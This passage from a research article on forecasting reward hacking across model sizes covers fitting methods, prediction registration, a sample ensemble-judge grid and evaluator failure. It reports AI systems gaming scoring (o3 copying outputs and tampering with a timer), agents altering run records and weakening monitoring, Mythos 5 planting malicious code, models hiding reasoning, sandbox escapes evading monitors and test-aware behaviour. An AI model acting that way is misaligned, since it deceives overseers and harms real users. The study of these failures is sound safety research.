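Canale also gives a formula for how precisely an experiment can estimate α. Let σ be the typical scatter of the logarithm of effort around the fitted line. For m evenly spaced sizes covering R factors of ten, the 95% interval extends on each side by

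tσ / √[(R ln 10)² · m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))],

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. Five sizes over two factors of ten, such as 0.7B to 70B, give 0.87σ. To know α to within 0.1, the experimenter needs a σ of about 0.11, which means pinning down the effort at each size to within about 11%. In the spam study σ was 0.59. With only five sizes, that much scatter would give an interval of about ±0.5, too wide to distinguish 0.6 from 1.

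Using three sizes over the same range widens the interval more than fourfold, to 3.9σ, because a line through three points leaves little information about scatter. Using seven sizes narrows it to 0.63σ. Halving the range R doubles the interval. Lourie and colleagues similarly recommend a few well-separated sizes over many close together.

### A good fit can predict badly

The formula assumes that a single power law is correct. Suppose the effort of preventing reward hacking has two parts, one for crude hacks and a small but faster-growing one for subtle hacks:

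effort = N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.2.

At N = 1, 10 and 100, the total is 1.01, 3.32 and 12.51. A power law fitted to the logarithms of these values has an exponent of 0.55 and is within 5% of each value. At N = 10,000 it predicts about 151, but the true value is 731.

The subtle part accounts for only 20% of the effort at N = 100 but 86% at N = 10,000. Canale proves that when effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to smaller N always predicts too little effort at larger N. The combined exponent is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each part's share of the effort. As N grows, the parts with the highest exponents make up more of the effort, so the average rises. Here it goes from 0.64 at N = 100 to 1.10 at N = 10,000, so effort at first grows more slowly than a budget proportional to N, and later grows faster. The proof doesn't cover parts that level off or disappear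 with scale, which can make a fit predict too much.

Holding out a larger size would have exposed the problem, because at N = 1,000 the fitted law predicts 43 and the true value is 71. Adding that point to the fit instead would have left no independent check.

A close fit isn't enough to choose which curve to extrapolate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two curves for how a 14B model's scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. One keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, and the other levels off. Both fitted the observed range well, but their predictions would move further apart as runs got longer.

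A successful forecast of this kind exists for longer training, though not for larger models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the share of mathematics problems that a policy solves after C GPU-hours as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8B policy's training, excluding the earliest part, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that methods that perform better than others with little compute can perform worse with more, so a ranking of mitigations based on short runs may not hold in longer ones.

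That forecast covered a doubling of compute, which is a much easier test than a tenfold increase in policy size. It also used a curve that can only rise. An experimenter forecasting gold reward needs a curve that can fall, because otherwise it would never predict overoptimisation, however well it fitted the first half of a run.

Comparing several curves requires two sets of larger models, one for choosing a curve and one for testing the choice. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curves on models of up to 34M parameters, then used 67M and 134M models for validation and 268M models for the final test.

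### Registering the prediction

Before training the largest policy, the experimenter should publish the predicted outcome with an interval, the rule for judging it, and the analysis code. Canale registered both studies on a public site. Wang stored a cryptographic hash of each plan, which can later prove that the plan didn't change.

When many candidate predictors are compared on few policy-judge pairings, one will often fit well by luck. After running eight pairings, Wang compared several measurements taken before training to see which best predicted how deeply the policy would fool the judge. A measure of how the judge's scores related to correctness had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then tested both formulas, unchanged, on three new judges. The average error was 0.188 for the first measure and 0.095 for AUC. Three judges are too few to establish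 that AUC is better, but the first measure's advantage had disappeared.

### A sample grid

Suppose a developer wants to know whether averaging the scores of five judges will still help a 72B policy. The task is competition mathematics, and the answer key, which the judges don't see, serves as the gold evaluator. Each ensemble contains five judges of the same size, each fine-tuned on a different sample of labelled answers, and is compared with one such judge. Each cell of the table gives the ratio of policy size to judge size.

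| Policy | 0.5B judges | 3B judges | 14B judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1.5B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 7B | 14 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 14B | 28 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 32B | 64 | 11 | 2.3 |
| 72B (held out) | Not run | Not run | 5.1 |

Some ratios of policy size to judge size appear twice in the grid. For example, a 7B policy with 3B judges and a 32B policy with 14B judges both have a ratio of about 2.3, so the ensemble should help them equally if only the ratio matters. The held-out ratio of 5.1 is within the range covered by the smaller policies, so the main difference in the held-out test is the policy's absolute size. The grid also allows a comparison at similar total judge size, since five 3B judges have about as many parameters as one 14B judge.

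The experiment needs 114 runs, not counting tuning. Each of the 15 smaller cells needs three runs with the ensemble and three without it, which makes 90. Training each of the five smaller policies on the answer key three times adds 15, and the held-out policy needs 9 more. Each run lasts twice as many steps as the policy with a single judge of the same size takes to reach its peak accuracy.

As in the debate study, the experiment measures what share of the accuracy gap between one judge and the answer key the ensemble closes. Suppose the ensemble closes about 50% of the gap for all five smaller policies with 14B judges. The developer then registers a prediction of 50% for the 72B policy, along with the rules in the table. The accuracies are invented to illustrate each result.

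| Verdict | One judge | Ensemble | Answer key | Share recovered | Rule for the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80% | Not meaningful | The loss from using one judge is below 2 points |
| Holds | 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% | The share is above 40% |
| Weakens | 60% | 64% | 80% | 20% | The share is between 0% and 40% |
| Reverses | 60% | 54% | 80% | −30% | The share is below 0% |

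The developer checks the rule for "unnecessary" first, because the share is unstable when there is almost no loss to recover. If an interval crosses a boundary, the developer reaches no verdict. With 2,000 test problems, the interval in the "holds" example would run from about 38% to 62%, just too wide to pass. With 10,000, it would run from 44% to 56%, before allowing for differences between training runs. The developer applies the same rules at peak accuracy and at the end of training, and reports both verdicts if they differ.

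## When do predictions from small models fail?

The precautions in the sample grid guard against chance results, uneven tuning and a badly chosen curve. They help less if the large policy can do something none of the smaller ones can, or if a test measures something different on a larger policy.

### Hacks that small policies can't carry out

Gao and colleagues warned that deliberate manipulation of the reward model might break their laws. They suspected that it might also cause sudden changes like those in Pan and colleagues' simulated agents.

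The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a change in how models arrive at hacks. Older systems mostly stumbled on high-scoring behaviour by trial and error, but newer frontier models often reason about how they will be scored and then choose an action that exploits the scoring.

The essay cites tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between 1% and 2% of o3's task attempts contained some attempt at reward hacking. In one, o3 had to write a fast GPU program and could see the scoring function, which timed the program and compared its output with a reference solution's. The model wrote code that copied the reference output, and in a comment it called this a "cheating route". It fixed an error that stopped the code from working, and later tampered with the timer.

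According to the essay, many such hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one that attempted them. To see why that makes them hard to forecast, suppose a hack has six steps that must all succeed, each independently of the others.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the hack | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.07 |
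| 60% | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 53% | 53 |

The weakest policy will probably never complete the hack during training, so training can't reinforce it. A model ladder in which every policy is too weak to complete the hack would show no successful hacking at any size, even while the skills it requires improved steadily from one size to the next.

Counting failed attempts to exploit a loophole, as well as successful ones, would give earlier warning. An experimenter can also describe the loophole to the small policy, as Golechha and colleagues did, and see whether it can exploit it. If it can't, the absence of hacking in the small policy is not evidence that a more capable policy wouldn't exploit the loophole.

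Detectors that read a policy's written reasoning face a related problem, because a larger policy may be able to follow a complicated plan without writing it out, while a small one may not. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some figures from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested.

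Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they leave content out without being told. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

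Small policies can manipulate a judge too, as Liu and colleagues' 8B policy did by inventing usage policies. Reinforcement learning can produce this behavior by rewarding variations that happen to work, without the policy planning it. Experiments on small models can therefore reveal some forms of manipulation, but they are poor evidence about forms that depend on planning several steps ahead.

### When the gold evaluator falls behind

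A forecast of gold reward is useful only if gold reward still tracks quality at the larger model size. The next table uses invented numbers to show a case where the evaluator stays the same while hacks become more common and harder to detect.

| Policy | True hacking rate | Share of hacks the evaluator catches | Measured hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 14B | 30% | 60% | 18% |
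| 72B | 40% | 30% | 12% |

If an evaluator catches 90% of the smallest policy's hacks but only 30% of the largest's, measured hacking can fall by a third while true hacking doubles. A mitigation that removed exactly the hacks this evaluator catches would reduce measured hacking to zero at every size, but it would leave 10% of the smallest policy's hacks and 70% of the largest's. Developers could easily end up with such a mitigation, because they use the evaluator's results to choose between versions.

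If an experimenter knows the share r of hacks that the evaluator catches, and the share f of honest responses that it wrongly flags, the true rate is

(measured rate − f) / (r − f).

If there are no false alarms and r, the share of hacks caught, is 0.3, the 72B policy's measured hacking rate of 12% implies a true rate of 12/0.3, or 40%. The experimenter can estimate r by planting known hacks among the responses at each model size. But people may plant cruder hacks than the policy writes, which would make the estimate of r too high. The correction also magnifies errors. When r is 0.3, an error of 1 percentage point in the measured rate becomes 3.3 points in the corrected rate. The errors grow as r approaches the false alarm rate f, and when the two are equal, no amount of data can reveal the true rate.

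A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each classify 80% of responses correctly as honest or hacked. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of responses, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they instead agree on 90%, both must be wrong on 15%. Agreement above 68% therefore suggests that the judges share errors, although it is easy to mistake for evidence that both are accurate.

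Judges from one family probably share more errors because they learned from similar data. The policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which is less surprising because OpenAI built both. Gao and colleagues had listed correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings.

Human evaluators can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people giving feedback rewarded it because it seemed to succeed. A gold model trained on such judgements would reward the same behaviour.

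Checking for reward hacks by hand can take a lot of effort. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built an agent to speed up GPU programs. The company's test ran the original program first, which left the correct answer in memory, and one "optimised" program simply reused that memory and computed nothing. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, Sakana missed this, and independent researchers found it only after the release. A commenter on the essay argues that people can still spot most hacks with enough effort because models are not yet far better than people at coding. By that reasoning, human checks will become less reliable as policies far surpass people at coding, though those policies most need checking.

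An experimenter can use a small policy to test whether an evaluator weaker than the policy can still measure if a mitigation works. On a task with an answer key, one could score a 14B policy with a judge chosen to trail it in capability by about as much as the gold evaluator will trail the 72B policy. If the mitigation holds according to the judge's scores but fails according to the answer key, the gold evaluator's results at 72B deserve little trust.

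The essay proposes a related experiment for mitigations, using a weaker and a stronger evaluator. The developer trains the policy not to use hacks that both can detect, then checks what happens to the hacks that only the stronger one can detect. If those hacks persist or increase, the training has taught the policy to avoid detection by the weaker evaluator. Similarly, when OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read the model's reasoning, the model stopped mentioning its hacks but hacked only slightly less.

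### When policies recognise tests

A policy that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested can distort a measured trend, even if its behaviour in ordinary use never changes. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

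Let a be the share of test cases in which suspicion of a test affects the policy's behaviour. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

(1 − a) × rate without the effect + a × rate with it.

Suppose a policy misbehaves 20% of the time without the effect and 2% of the time with it, and a mitigation lowers these rates to 5% and 1%. The table shows what happens if only *a* changes as policies grow.

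| Share of cases affected | Measured without the mitigation | Measured with it | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 4.6% | 13.6 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 |
| 96% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.6 |

The mitigation appears to become unnecessary, but it still reduces misbehaviour by 15 percentage points when the policy doesn't suspect it is being tested. Testing more model sizes would estimate the misleading trend more precisely without correcting it.

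The 96% AISI reported does not measure a, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring it. Investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge rated whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

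It isn't obvious whether a model that suspects a test will behave better or worse. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Suspecting a test may have made bad behaviour more likely in this case. If so, a test could overstate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

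They also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore does little to excuse the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discarding the cases that mention one would also leave little data. If a model mentions a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 remain, and finding no misbehaviour in those 40 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

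According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

In the gold-model design, the policy has no separate test to recognise, because the gold evaluator scores responses that the policy wrote for the proxy. Tests for wider misalignment, such as those used to assess inoculation prompting, usually put the policy in an artificial situation that it might recognise. Researchers can run two versions of these tests at every policy size, one with as many signs of a test removed as possible, and see whether the difference in results grows with size. They can also check records of real use, though these reveal only the failures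 that someone notices.

### When low capability looks like a working safeguard

A policy can also pass an honest test because it isn't yet able to do the harm. The probability of harm is roughly

probability of an attempt × probability that the policy is capable of it × probability that the safeguard fails.

Suppose policies attempt a harmful hack in 10% of cases. If a policy can carry out only 1% of its attempts and the safeguard never works, harm occurs in 0.1% of cases. A fully capable policy with a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts causes harm at the same rate. But if the first policy's successor can carry out half of its attempts, harm rises to 5% of cases, even though the attempt rate and the safeguard haven't changed.

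A conclusion that a model poses low risk can depend heavily on how capable the model is. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is more a judgement of Anthropic's case than a test of the safeguards.

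Earlier reviews also relied partly on judgments about capability. In 2025, METR thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. Reviewing Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) worried that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the alignment assessment. It was more confident that the risk was very low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability.

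Arguments of this kind stop holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

For reward hacking, the equivalent mistake would be to credit a lock on the test files with preventing a 4B coding policy from reward hacking when the policy was too weak to get around any lock. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by measuring the three terms separately. They can instruct the policy to try to hack the reward, to test its capability, and have people or a stronger model attack the safeguard, to test whether it works.

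AISI's sandbox test separates some of these terms. Models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which came from an undisclosed developer. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its test runs, even with its safeguards switched off. If it refused that often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there. An earlier model that never refused and escaped undetected in 14% of runs would look almost as dangerous by that overall rate, despite being much worse at escaping.

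The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. This could mean either that the monitor is good at spotting complex escapes or that the models carry them out clumsily. Only the monitor's skill would help against a more capable model.

### How far a successful forecast reaches

Smooth trends have sometimes predicted results well outside the data they were based on. The best example in this field is still the best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then checked at 60,000. The curve could have changed shape over that range but didn't, which is good evidence that overoptimisation can be regular enough to forecast.

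However, the extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests. That increase raises the KL divergence from 5.9 to 10.0 nats, and the formula uses the square root of the divergence, which rises by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The policy, the proxy and the gold model also all stayed the same.

Best-of-n also doesn't test most of the ways a forecast can fail. The starting policy could already write all 60,000 responses, so it had no opportunity to learn a new strategy from the reward. The forecast's success supports predicting gold reward at somewhat larger n with the same models. It is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where the policy does learn, and no evidence about a larger policy.

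In the same paper, however, the researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for proxy reward, and their fits consistently underestimated it at larger divergences. They preferred their reinforcement learning formula partly because the alternatives extrapolated worse, so its success at extrapolating is not an independent test, unlike the best-of-n result. They also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which scored close to chance and did not fit the trend. The smooth relationship with reward model size therefore held only above a certain size.

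Developers make a similar inference about whole models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in its newer ones. The report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might be aware of being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes.

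A record of forecasts from one policy size to the next would be more relevant than the best-of-n result. In the sample grid, the developer could fit the results for the three smallest policies and predict the 14B result, then refit and predict the 32B result. Two correct predictions would give some support for extrapolating from 32B to 72B, which is about as large a step as 14B to 32B. They would give much weaker support for extrapolating to a frontier policy many times larger, where even a slight curve in the trend could matter and the policy might have skills that nobody had measured in the smaller ones.
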